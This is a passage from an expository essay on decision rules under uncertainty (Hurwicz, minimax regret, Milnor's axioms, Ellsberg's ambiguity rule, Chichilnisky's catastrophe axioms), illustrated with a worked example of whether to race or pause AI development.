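In a second post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), Pettigrew objects that the criterion is too narrow because it ignores all middling outcomes. Two options with the same best and worst payoffs score equally for every α, even if one dominates the other by being better in a third state and never worse. For example, if pausing had payoffs of 100, 85, 80 and 0, the criterion would produce a tie, just as maximin did.

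We could handle this case by discarding dominated options before applying the criterion. But if racing's best payoff were 100.1, racing would no longer be dominated, and the criterion would select it for any α above 0, even though it gains only a tenth of a point in S1 and leads to extinction in S2. Pettigrew and Gustafsson both found that adding the stronger dominance principle to the original conditions produces a contradiction.

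Pettigrew's remedy is to drop the merging condition and give a weight to every rank:

score(option) = α₁ × [worst payoff] + α₂ × [second-worst payoff] + … + αₙ × [best payoff], with weights that add up to 1

The original criterion is the special case in which every weight except the first and last is zero. If all the weights are positive, an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better scores higher.

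On the original running table, the payoffs from worst to best are 0, 0, 80 and 100 for racing and 0, 0, 85 and 90 for pausing. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, racing scores 17 and pausing 17.25. Equal weights give the same result as the Laplace rule, with 45 for racing and 43.75 for pausing. Pausing wins when the weight on the second-best payoff is more than twice the weight on the best. The choice now depends on how a cautious person distributes the weights, which is an improvement on Hurwicz's rule, where any weight on the best case selects racing.

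However, the decision maker now has to find four weights instead of one, and a new set if someone splits S3 into a pandemic and a war. A reader of Pettigrew's first post suggested that this difficulty is unavoidable, since someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the middling cases. Pettigrew's view that the weights are attitudes to risk offers a reply, but it requires people to know how much more they care about their second-worst outcome than their third-worst, without any idea of how likely either is.

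## What each rule gives up: the axioms of 1951 to 1957 and after

On the running table, minimax regret selects pausing, the Hurwicz criterion selects racing, and maximin ranks the two equally. One way to choose between such rules is to list conditions that any sensible rule should meet and check which rules meet them. Mathematicians and statisticians tried this in the early 1950s and found that some reasonable conditions contradict each other, so no rule can meet them all. Minimax regret violates the condition that adding an option should not change the ranking of the others. Someone can therefore change which option the rule selects by proposing another that nobody wants.

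### Milnor's ten conditions

The best-known list comes from a memorandum for RAND, a research institute in California. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the main rules by the conditions they satisfy, and a printed version followed in 1954. Hurwicz took his own conditions of 1951 from a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, according to Pettigrew's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. Luce and Raiffa (1957) summarise Milnor's results in their textbook *Games and Decisions*. In plain words, they are:

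| Condition | What it requires | Maximin | Hurwicz (α above 0) | Minimax regret | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the options, allowing ties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The labels of options and states make no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds as payoffs approach a limit does not reverse at the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
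| Linearity | Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state makes no difference | **No** | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Column duplication | Listing a state twice makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
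| Convexity | If two options tie, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Special row adjunction | Adding a dominated option does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the rules fail one condition each, and Hurwicz's rule fails two. Counting failures is a poor way to choose a rule, because some conditions matter much more than others.

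Strong domination applies only when one option is better than another in every state, which never happens on the running table because every option has a payoff of 0 in S4. A stricter condition would also rank an option higher when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, but Gustafsson notes that maximin, Hurwicz's criterion and minimax regret all violate it. Discarding dominated options first would help, but the rules would then violate continuity. For example, suppose one option has payoffs of 0 and 4 and another has payoffs of 0.01 and 3. Maximin selects the second option, and would do so even if the 0.01 were a millionth. If it were exactly 0, the first option would dominate and be selected instead.

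Column linearity is the condition that separates minimax regret from maximin. A smaller invented table, with its own scale, shows how it works. On this scale, 0 is a catastrophe but not the worst one possible.

| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10 | 0 |
| Pausing | 4 | 7 |

Maximin selects pausing, whose worst payoff is 4, against 0 for racing. Suppose both options paid 10 points more if AI is unsafe, for reasons unrelated to the choice. Racing would then pay 10 in either state, while pausing would pay 4 if AI is safe and 17 if it is unsafe, so maximin would switch to racing. This seems wrong, because the difference between the two payoffs in each state hasn't changed. Regrets depend only on those differences, so minimax regret still selects pausing.

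Luce and Raiffa prefer an argument for column linearity that they credit to Herman Rubin. Suppose you must choose an option before learning whether your choice will count. There is a known probability that it will, and otherwise the payoff will depend only on the state. Since your choice makes no difference in the second case, it seems right to choose as if it will count. A pessimist may not agree. If one option pays 0 in the first state and −9 in the second, and another pays −10 and 0, a pessimist would take the first option to avoid the −10. Now add an even chance that the choice won't count and that both options will pay 1,000 in the first state and 0 in the second. The expected payoffs become 500 and −4.5 for the first option, and 495 and 0 for the second, so the pessimist switches to avoid the −4.5. Luce and Raiffa suspect that most people would find this choice hard, but would accept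 Rubin's condition once they heard it and stay with the first option.

More recent work supports treating this as the main difference between the rules. Stoye (2011), in *Theory and Decision*, finds that the axiom favouring minimax regret over maximin is von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. It requires that mixing each of two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged.

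Hurwicz's criterion also fails convexity, because it rewards a high best payoff. Suppose one option has payoffs of 0, 1 and 0 in three states and another has payoffs of 1, 0 and 0. With an α of 0.75, both score 0.75. A fair coin toss between them always ends in one of these two tied options, but it scores 0.375, because its expected payoff is 0.5 in each of the first two states and 0 in the third. Luce and Raiffa imagine Hurwicz replying that an optimist enjoys looking forward to a big win. He might add, perhaps facetiously, that he started from maximin and invented the index to appease people who found it too pessimistic. They think the argument against convexity is rather weak.

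Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that Milnor's conditions lead to maximin only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. A firm whose profits are always lower in a recession than in a boom could ignore the recession and still satisfy every condition. The same problem arises with S4 on the running table, where extinction is the only possible result. Someone could accept every condition behind maximin and still ignore S4. Doing so would break a tie that S4 alone had caused, but racing and pausing tie even without S4.

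### Why no rule meets all ten

Five of the conditions are enough to force the Laplace rule: ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity. Maskin credits this theorem to Milnor. The two-state table shows why it holds:

1. Add an option that pays 5 in both states, which is racing's average payoff, and suppose that racing ranks above it. Subtracting 5 from each column changes nothing, so an option paying 5 and −5 must rank above one paying 0 and 0.
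2. Subtract another 5 from the first column and add 5 to the second. Racing now pays 0 and 0, and it must rank above the added option, which pays −5 and 5. By symmetry, −5 and 5 is as good as 5 and −5, so 0 and 0 must rank above 5 and −5. This contradicts step 1. Supposing that racing ranks below the added option leads to the same contradiction, so racing must tie with a certain 5.
3. By the same argument, pausing ties with a certain 5.5. Strong domination puts 5.5 above 5, so pausing ranks above racing. Row adjunction then allows us to remove the added options without changing that ranking.

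The result is a ranking by average payoff, as under the Laplace rule. But suppose we list "AI is safe" twice, once with rain on the day of the decision and once without. The averages become about 6.7 for racing and 5 for pausing, so the ranking reverses, which violates column duplication. Therefore, no rule can meet all ten conditions.

Someone who likes several of the rules might let them vote. Luce and Raiffa show that this can fail too. Take three options with these payoffs in three states:

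- A: 2, 12 and −3
- B: 5, 5 and −1
- C: 0, 10 and −2

Maximin ranks the options B, C, A. Hurwicz's criterion with an α of 0.25 ranks them C, A, B, and the Laplace rule ranks them A, B, C. Two rules rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so a majority vote among the rules produces a cycle.

### Chernoff's objections to minimax regret

Chernoff published his own study of the conditions in 1954, and Luce and Raiffa quote its three objections to minimax regret. One is that nobody has shown that differences in utility measure regret. For example, falling from 5 to 3 may not be as regrettable as falling from 11 to 9. The lottery method gives these equal gaps a meaning, since someone with such utilities would be indifferent between an even chance of 11 or 3 and an even chance of 9 or 5. But that describes how they would gamble at known odds, and doesn't show that they should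 treat the two losses as equally serious when the odds are unknown.

Chernoff also complained that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. Suppose that racing scores 0.1 if AI is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, while pausing scores 0 if AI is safe and 50 if it is unsafe. With only these options, minimax regret selects pausing. A third option, a crash programme without safety precautions, scores 100 if AI is safe and −60 if it is unsafe. Adding it makes the largest regret 99.9 for racing, 100 for pausing and 110 for the crash programme. Minimax regret now selects racing because it is 0.1 points better than pausing if AI is safe, although pausing is 50 points better if AI is unsafe. This can't happen with just two options, because the one with the largest advantage in any single state has the smaller maximum regret.

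That example already involves the objection Chernoff considered very serious, which is that an undesirable option can change the choice among the others. In the earlier two-state table, racing has a largest regret of 7 and pausing has one of 6, so pausing wins. Suppose a crash programme would pay 13 if AI is safe and −5 if it is unsafe:

| | AI is safe | AI is unsafe | Largest regret without the crash programme | Largest regret with it |
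|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Pausing | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Crash programme | 13 | −5 | – | 12 |

The best available payoff if AI is safe rises from 10 to 13, which adds 3 to the regret of both racing and pausing in that state. Pausing already had its largest regret there, so its maximum rises to 9. Racing's largest regret is in the other state, so its maximum stays at 7 and racing now wins. Adding the crash programme has changed the choice from pausing to racing, even though the programme itself ranks last.

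Luce and Raiffa illustrate how odd this is with a doctor who must say whether a patient has tuberculosis and decides that the patient does. When a nurse points out that he could also answer "undecided", the doctor tells her to mark the patient not tubercular. He breaks the condition that adding options can never turn a rejected option into the chosen one. Luce and Raiffa are sympathetic to this condition, though they describe the various conditions on menus as somewhat controversial. They also point out that a set of nine conditions, none of which mentions ignorance, rules out maximin, Hurwicz's criterion and minimax regret, while the Laplace rule meets all nine.

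An obvious repair is to compare the options two at a time, calculating regret within each pair. Pausing then beats racing, with a maximum regret of 6 against 7, whether or not there is a crash programme. With two states, though, this always picks the option with the higher total payoff, as the Laplace rule does. With three states, there may be no winner. In Luce and Raiffa's example, the options pay (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

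### Why the menu might matter

Sometimes it is sensible to change one's mind when the options change. Luce and Raiffa describe a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who can have salmon or steak. He doesn't trust the kitchen, so he orders the salmon. The waiter then adds that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he switches to steak because he infers that only a good restaurant would serve them.

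A proposal for a crash programme might be informative in the same way, since experienced engineers who are willing to attempt one may have evidence that AI is safe. But minimax regret would switch to racing even if everyone had already known the engineers' opinion, because it uses only the payoffs. Luce and Raiffa advise redefining the states so that the menu no longer gives evidence about which state is true. The reversal in the two-state table happens without any new information, so this defence does not apply to it.

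A better defence is that regret measures how much a decision maker loses by not knowing which state is true. Someone who knew that AI was safe would choose the crash programme and get 13, so in that state a decision maker who races loses 3 points and one who pauses loses 9. If the crash programme was possible all along, the table with two options understated both losses, and adding the third option corrected them.

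This defence makes the rule coherent, but it doesn't fully answer Chernoff's objection. Choosing racing over pausing gains 6 points if AI is safe and loses 7 if it is unsafe, whatever other options are available. The defence explains why adding the crash programme changes how much can be lost by not knowing whether AI is safe. But someone who has to decide without knowing, and would never risk a payoff of −5, may still wonder why an unattractive third option should affect the choice between racing and pausing.

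Sarver (2008), by contrast, shows in *Anticipating Regret* that people who expect to feel regret may want fewer options. Such a person would have a reason to keep the crash programme off the menu, since the smallest achievable maximum regret is 6 without it and 7 with it. If regret instead measures the loss due to ignorance, leaving out a possible option does not reduce that loss and only hides part of it.

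The axioms also support a different kind of defence, that minimax regret gives up only part of row adjunction. Puppe and Schlag show this by giving maximin and minimax regret six shared conditions and two more each. Under maximin, no added option may change the ranking of the others, but the independence condition covers only mixtures with a prospect whose payoff is the same in every state. Under minimax regret, independence also covers prospects whose payoffs vary between states, but an added option may change the ranking if it would be the single best option in at least one state. Choosing between the rules then means choosing between two kinds of consistency, and minimax regret is no longer obviously the less reasonable rule.

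### When advocates write the menu

These defences assume that the menu of options is given. In a dispute over AI policy, laboratories, campaigners and officials propose the options, and many of them already know which result they want.

The weaker menu condition stops an advocate from changing the result by adding a dominated option, or one that is mediocre in every state. But it allows the crash programme to change the result, because the programme is the single best option if AI is safe. In the two-state table, an advocate of racing needs only an option whose payoff is more than 11 if AI is safe and bad enough otherwise that it isn't chosen. A payoff of −1,000 if AI is unsafe would work as well as −5, so it doesn't help opponents to prove that the crash programme would be a disaster. They would have to show that its payoff if AI is safe is 11 or less, which is a claim about a technology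 that nobody has built.

Advocates of pausing could respond by proposing another option, such as a worldwide ban on making advanced chips, with a payoff of −5 if AI is safe and 11 if it is unsafe. With all four options available, the largest regret is 11 for racing, 9 for pausing, 16 for the crash programme and 18 for the ban, so pausing wins again. Racing's supporters could then propose a more ambitious crash programme. Nobody has to want any of the added options, and the winner may depend on who makes the last proposal.

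Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) gives axioms for a model that combines aversion to regret with judgements about how likely the states are. One special case extends Savage's rule to partial knowledge of the probabilities, represented by a set of distributions. It selects the option whose largest expected regret across the set is smallest.

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of AI being unsafe is between 45% and 55%. Without the crash programme, the largest expected regret is 3.85 for racing and 3.3 for pausing. With it, the figures are 5.2 for racing, 4.95 for pausing and 6.6 for the crash programme, so pausing still has the lowest. To change the result, the added option would need a payoff above 15.5 if AI is safe, instead of above 11. If everyone agreed that the chance of AI being unsafe was at least 47%, pausing would have a lower expected regret than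 racing under every distribution in the set, and no added option could make racing's largest expected regret lower than pausing's.

With a single probability distribution, minimax regret ranks options as expected utility does, and the menu has no effect. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this connection to treat a person's reversals when the menu changes as a sign of how much ambiguity they perceive. The same connection makes minimax regret easiest to manipulate by changing the menu when people know least about the probabilities, which is when they have most reason to use it.

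Another safeguard is to fix the best achievable payoff in each state before anyone proposes a policy, and to measure every option's shortfall from those figures. Adding or removing an option would then not change how the others rank. If a panel set the best achievable payoffs at 13 and 7, racing would win even if nobody proposed a crash programme, whereas if it set them at 10 and 7, pausing would win. The panel would also need to decide whether to count options that were once possible but have since lapsed. Hayashi (2008) examines this problem of consistency over time in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*. Advocates would still try to influence the panel's figures, but they would have to argue about what AI could achieve, and could not change the result just by adding an option.

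## The probabilities hidden in rules that use none, 1950 to 1962 and after

Minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion don't require probabilities, but someone who follows either rule often makes the same choice as an expected-utility maximiser with some particular set of probabilities. Critics conclude that the rules are unexamined probability judgements. Defenders reply that a person can make the same choice as someone who holds those probabilities without holding them.

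### Wald's least favourable distribution

Wald treated a statistical decision as a game in which the experimenter picks a procedure and Nature picks the true state. If Nature picks at random, the probabilities it uses form a prior, which is a distribution over the states before any observations. A Bayes solution is the procedure with the lowest expected loss under a given prior. The least favourable prior is the one that makes this lowest expected loss as high as possible. Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for that prior.

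With regret as the loss in the running table, let p1 to p4 be the probabilities of the four states. Racing then has an expected regret of 85p2, and pausing has one of 10p1 + 80p3. The least favourable distribution makes the smaller of these as large as possible. It gives no probability to S4, where neither option has any regret, or to S1, where pausing has a regret of only 10, compared with 80 in S3. With only S2 and S3 left, the smaller expected regret is largest when the two are equal, at 85p2 = 80p3. This puts 80/165 (about 48%) on S2 and 85/165 (about 52%) on S3.

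Under this distribution, each option has an expected regret of about 41.2, which is also the largest expected regret of the minimax-regret mixture. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for two options as the product of their largest regrets divided by the sum of those regrets, here 85 × 80 / 165.

The mixture is therefore a best reply to the least favourable distribution, but so are racing outright and pausing outright, because the two options tie under it. Someone who held these probabilities would have no reason to randomise, so the distribution is consistent with the mixture but doesn't explain why anyone would choose it.

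Wald didn't regard such distributions as beliefs. According to Giocoli, he rejected the Bayesian philosophy of probability as early as 1939 and used hypothetical priors because they helped him prove theorems. In his 1950 book he recommended minimax when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it.

### Equal odds with two options and two states

The link to probabilities is simpler if the decision maker has to choose one option outright. With two options and two states, minimax regret then always agrees with expected utility calculated with equal probabilities. Suppose option A is better by a in one state and option B is better by b in the other. A's largest regret is b and B's is a, so minimax regret selects A when a is greater than b. If the states are equally likely, A's expected utility exceeds B's by (a − b)/2, which is positive exactly when a is greater than b.

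Manski's *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) gives a medical version. One treatment has a known welfare of U, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other has an expected welfare of 1 − p, where p is an unknown probability. A clinician who knows nothing about p and follows minimax regret will choose the first treatment if U is above 1/2, just as if p were 1/2. If the clinician knows that p lies within some range, minimax regret leads to the same choice as setting p to the midpoint. With a range of 10% to 40%, for example, the clinician chooses as if p were 25%.

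In larger tables, minimax regret can differ from the Laplace rule, which gives every state equal probability. On the running table, the Laplace rule selects racing and minimax regret selects pausing. Someone who gave S2 and S3 equal probability and ruled out S1 and S4 would also pause. With two options, minimax regret always selects the option that would be best if there were even odds between two states, the ones in which each option has its greatest advantage over the other.

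Even with only two states, a third option can make minimax regret and equal probabilities favour different choices. In the earlier table with the crash programme, minimax regret selects racing, but equal probabilities still favour pausing.

### Break-even odds

Once there are probabilities, regrets and payoffs lead to the same choice. An option's expected regret is the expected value of the best available payoff minus the option's own expected payoff, and the best available payoff is the same whichever option we assess. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* shows, minimising expected regret is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. On the running table, racing has the higher expected utility when:

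10p1 + 80p3 > 85p2

The probability of S4 doesn't appear because both options have the same payoff in that state. Each of the other three probabilities is weighted by the difference between the two options' payoffs in its state.

Break-even odds are the ratio of probabilities at which two options have equal expected utility. If only S1 and S2 are possible, the break-even odds are 85 to 10, so racing is better only if S1 is more than 8.5 times as likely as S2. If only S3 and S2 are possible, they are 85 to 80, and racing is better if S3 is even slightly more likely than S2. (If extinction were a much larger loss, the ten points in S1 would hardly count, and the choice would depend almost entirely on which of S2 and S3 was likelier.)

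With S1 at 70% and S3 at 10%, the options break even when S2 has a probability of about 17.6%. On these figures, someone who puts S2 at 2% and someone who puts it at 12% would both race. They need to agree only on which side of the threshold the probability lies, which is much easier than agreeing on the probability itself. Analysts using RAND's robust decision making later reported thresholds of this kind.

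### When the optimism index acts like a probability

When one state gives every option its best payoff and another gives every option its worst, as on the running table, the Hurwicz α acts like the probability of the good state. The same is true in the umbrella example, where the threshold for α is 5/6 and leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility when the chance of dry weather is above 5/6.

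The match fails when the options do well in different states. In the earlier two-state table, racing has payoffs of 10 if AI is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, while pausing has payoffs of 4 and 7. With an α of 0.55, racing scores 5.5 and pausing scores 5.65, so the criterion selects pausing. But if AI has a 55% chance of being safe, pausing has an expected utility of 5.35, and racing is better. The criterion puts the weight of 0.55 on safe AI when it scores racing and on unsafe AI when it scores pausing, so no single probability of safe AI produces both scores.

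### Savage's change of mind

Savage's 1954 book started from the idea that if someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, this is a sign that they think it more likely. Savage set out postulates under which a person's choices reveal a consistent set of probabilities and the person acts as if maximising expected utility. One postulate requires a complete ranking of the options. Another, the sure-thing principle, says that the choice between two options should not depend on their payoffs in any state where those payoffs are equal. Maximin breaks this principle because S4, where both options lead to extinction, can make them tie.

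The book also tried to justify the standard methods of statistics with personal probability, but failed. In his preface to the 1972 edition, Savage writes that "Freud alone could explain" how his promise to do so survived so many revisions of the manuscript. He lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of the school that defines probability as long-run frequency.

By then he thought that merely refusing dominated procedures led almost inevitably to personal probabilities. Wald had supplied the mathematics by showing that, under general conditions, any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, or a limiting case of one, is dominated by a procedure that is. This result guarantees that some prior fits each undominated procedure, but not that the same prior fits a person's choices in different problems, as we would expect if the prior were a belief. Savage's postulates do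 require this consistency, so the dispute is about whether a reasonable person has to accept them.

### Ellsberg's urns

An economist at RAND, Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), argued that reasonable people sometimes reject the postulates deliberately. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and can bet on its colour:

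| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. They should then think "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", since yellow adds the same probability to both. Yet the same people commonly prefer to bet on "black or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because changing the prize for yellow equally in both bets reverses the preference.

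Ellsberg questioned people informally and called for controlled experiments. But he found that several sophisticated respondents kept their choices after reconsidering the postulates. Savage was one of them, at least when Ellsberg last tested him.

Maximin, the Hurwicz criterion and minimax regret don't explain these choices either, because under each of them the bets in either comparison tie. Ellsberg thought that such rules suit complete ignorance, whereas the player here knows that a third of the balls are red. He used "ambiguity" for the range between ignorance and known risk, where people have some information but little confidence in it. His rule for such cases is:

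score(option) = ρ × [expected utility under the best-guess distribution] + (1 − ρ) × [the lowest expected utility under any reasonable distribution]

The weight ρ, from 0 to 1, is the person's confidence in their best guess. Ellsberg's example gives the $100 prize a utility of 6, each colour a best-guess probability of one third, and ρ a value of 1/4. Betting on red scores 2 and betting on black 0.5, while "red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" 4. These scores match the common choices. If a sample from the urn raised ρ to 3/4, the score for black would rise to 1.5 and the score for "red or yellow" to 3.5, so both gaps would narrow.

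Ellsberg noted that a more hopeful person might consider the best reasonable expectation instead of the worst. Using both gives:

score(option) = ρ × [best guess] + (1 − ρ) × [α × highest expected utility + (1 − α) × lowest]

Suppose again that S3 and S4 each have a probability of 10%, that S2 lies between 10% and 30%, and that the best guess for S2 is 15%. Racing has a best-guess expected utility of 73 and a lowest of 58, while pausing has 71.25 and 70.5. Ellsberg's rule selects racing only if ρ is above about 0.88. Giving the best and worst expectations equal weight lowers that threshold to about 0.63. The choice depends on how far the decision maker trusts the 15%, which neither plain expected utility nor minimax regret takes into account.

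*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for statistical decisions, with weight λ on a stated prior and the rest on minimax regret. This rule achieves at least a fraction λ of the improvement in average regret that the best rule for that prior would achieve.

Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that Ellsberg's rule counts bad possibilities twice, because the best guess already includes them. He replied that someone with little confidence in a best guess has good reason to prefer an option that does tolerably well if the guess is wrong. This seems right for large, one-off decisions. But he recognised that the rule also favours familiar policies over innovations. It sometimes does so even when the familiar policy is very risky.

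### Does a matching prior amount to a belief?

Critics of minimax regret can point to its strange matching priors. The least favourable distribution for the running table gives S1 probability zero, so the mixture is a best reply for someone certain that AI is not simply safe. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the rule uses data to select one of two medical treatments. Once updated on the data, every least favourable prior assigns probability one to the treatments differing by about 0.023, which the data make highly implausible. People would not take the recommendation seriously if a statistician justified it with that belief.

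Manski objects to the alternative of stating a prior just because the theory needs one. He accepts credible priors, but in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) he argues that people often can't provide one. Some Bayesians then suggest a default prior, but they disagree about which to use, and the choice can change the decision. In the running table, equal probabilities for all four states favour racing, while equal probabilities for S2 and S3 alone favour pausing. Dominitz and Manski likewise find little credible basis for choosing a prior in research with missing data.

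In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) warns of a wider danger he calls "incredible certitude", which means drawing exact conclusions from unsupported assumptions. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. He recommends considering every hypothesis that fits the evidence and choosing an action with a rule such as minimax regret, without accepting any one hypothesis.

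Another good reason not to read the matching prior as a belief is that it changes with the payoffs. If pausing had a payoff of 40 instead of 85 in S2, the least favourable probability of S2 would rise from about 48% to 67%. That change lowers the value of the future that pausing would save, but it doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. Ellsberg made the same point about his own rule. In his urn example, the weight on a black ball is 1/12 for someone betting on black and 7/12 for someone betting on "red or yellow". The player chooses to act as though the worst were somewhat more likely than their best guess suggests, without actually expecting it.

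The menu can also change the matching prior. In the two-state table, pausing is the better choice only if AI has less than about a 54% chance of being safe. Once the crash programme is available, minimax regret selects racing, which is best only if that chance is between about 54% and 62.5%. A critic could fairly say that probabilities which change when someone proposes a bad option are worse than an honest guess. Manski argues in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that independence from the menu is not a virtue in itself. He adds that when minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated.

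Manski's reply shows that following the rule doesn't commit anyone to a hidden belief, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore probabilities altogether. Someone with no idea how likely the states are can reasonably use minimax regret. However, anyone who thinks S3 is much more likely than S2 knows enough to see that racing is better, even without a complete prior.

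## Axioms that give rare catastrophes decisive weight, from the 1990s

Someone with only rough probabilities can avoid relying on them entirely by also giving the worst case separate weight. The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a rule of this kind in 1952. In the 1990s the economist Graciela Chichilnisky went further, with axioms under which some catastrophes influence a decision however improbable they are. Both approaches can be used to choose between two options when only one risks the catastrophe, but if both risk the same one, the choice depends on expected utility.

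### Expected utility with a floor

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, considered a statistician who can guess a prior from past experience but doesn't fully trust it. They suggested that the statistician first limit how far a procedure's largest expected loss may exceed the minimax level, then choose the procedure within that limit that has the lowest average loss under the guessed prior.

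In terms of payoffs, this means choosing the option with the highest expected utility among those whose worst payoff is tolerable. With a 10% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 16.2 and a worst payoff of 0, while taking it guarantees 15. A walker who won't risk a payoff below 10 therefore takes the umbrella, but would leave it at home if they could tolerate a payoff of 0.

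Decision theorists often write the same idea as a weighted sum:

score(option) = λ × [the option's expected utility] + (1 − λ) × [the option's worst payoff]

The weight λ, from 0 to 1, is the decision maker's trust in the probabilities. If λ is above 0, the chosen option has the highest expected utility among the options whose worst payoffs are at least as good as its own, so choosing λ amounts to setting a floor on the worst payoff. Ellsberg's rule gives the same score if every possible distribution counts as reasonable, because the lowest expected utility is then the worst payoff.

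In the running table, both options have a worst payoff of 0, so their scores are λ times their expected utilities, and any λ above 0 gives the same choice as expected utility. For example, with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, racing scores 78λ and the other option scores 71.5λ. This breaks the tie better than the Hurwicz criterion, which would depend only on the best payoffs here, but the worst case no longer affects the choice.

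The worst payoffs can affect the choice if they differ between options. If refuges gave pausing a payoff of 20 in S3 and S4, its expected utility under the original probabilities would be 75.5, still below racing's 78. But racing would then win only if λ were above about 0.89.

The weighted sum gives the worst payoff the same extra weight whether its probability is one in ten or one in a trillion. Chichilnisky's axioms require something close to this, though many people would call it a fault.

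### How a rare event drops out of a comparison

Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000) addresses climate change and similar dangers, which she describes as improbable events with major and usually irreversible losses. She proves that expected utility is "insensitive" to such events if payoffs are bounded above and below. This means that for any two options with different expected utilities, a sufficiently improbable event cannot reverse their order, whatever payoffs it brings.

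The proof uses the running table, where racing leads by 6.5 points of expected utility under the original probabilities and payoffs run from 0 to 100. Changing the payoffs within an event that has a 3% probability can lower racing's expected utility by at most 3 points and raise pausing's by at most 3. That shrinks the lead by at most 6 points, so racing stays ahead. The same is true for any event with a probability below 3.25%.

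This result is weaker than the word "insensitive" suggests. Expected utility counts every event in proportion to its probability, with no fixed cutoff below which it ignores events. If racing led by only a hundredth of a point, an event with a probability of one in ten thousand could reverse the choice. Chichilnisky's complaint amounts to saying that proportional weight is too little for a catastrophe.

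One of her examples doesn't support that complaint. She calculates that losing all the irrigation water and farm produce in the United States would reduce gross domestic product by at most 2.5%. That figure is an absurd measure of the harm because it uses national income as the payoff. An expected-utility calculation would count the loss as enormous if the payoff reflected people starving.

Her three axioms for scoring options are, in words:

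- **Linearity and continuity.** Adding two options' payoffs state by state adds their scores, and multiplying an option's payoffs by a number multiplies its score by the same number. Options with nearly equal payoffs in every state have nearly equal scores.
- **Sensitivity to rare events.** For at least some pairs of options, changing payoffs only in events of arbitrarily small probability can reverse the ranking.
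- **Sensitivity to frequent events.** The ranking can't depend solely on what happens in the rarest states.

Expected utility meets the axioms on linearity and frequent events but not the one on rare events. A rule based only on the most remote states would fail the axiom on frequent events.

### The continuity axiom Chichilnisky rejects

In *The topology of fear* (2009), Chichilnisky traces the insensitivity to an axiom called monotone continuity, which Kenneth Arrow used in his account of expected utility. Suppose someone prefers option A to option B. Take a series of shrinking events that have no state in common, such as the arrival of an asteroid more than one kilometre wide, more than two, more than three and so on. Change A so that it brings death whenever a given event in the series happens. Monotone continuity requires that, for events far enough along the series, the person still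 prefers the changed A to B. The same must hold if B is changed instead, or if the new outcome is something other than death.

Chichilnisky proves that, with bounded payoffs, a ranking satisfies this axiom exactly when it is insensitive to rare events. Anyone who wants rare catastrophes to influence the ranking must therefore reject the axiom.

Arrow gave an example that makes monotone continuity look doubtful. Most people prefer one cent to nothing, and nothing to death. The axiom implies that they should also prefer one cent with a small enough chance of death to getting nothing. Arrow admitted that this might sound outrageous, but suggested replacing the cent with a billion dollars. Many people would accept a tiny risk of death for that much, and the cent may differ only in how small the risk would have to be.

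### A term for the remotest states

The theorem in both papers is that a ranking meeting all three axioms must have the form:

score(option) = λ × [expected utility] + (1 − λ) × [tail term]

λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The tail term depends only on payoffs in ever rarer states. In the simplest version, there are infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 has probability one half, and each later state is half as likely as the one before. If an option's payoffs approach a limit as the state number rises, that limit is its tail term.

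Suppose racing has a utility of 100 in the first 29 states and leads to extinction, with a utility of 0, from the thirtieth state on. Pausing has a utility of 90 in every state. Racing has an expected utility of almost exactly 100, because the total chance of extinction is about two in a billion. Its tail term is 0, so it scores 100λ, while pausing scores 90. Pausing scores higher if λ is below 0.9.

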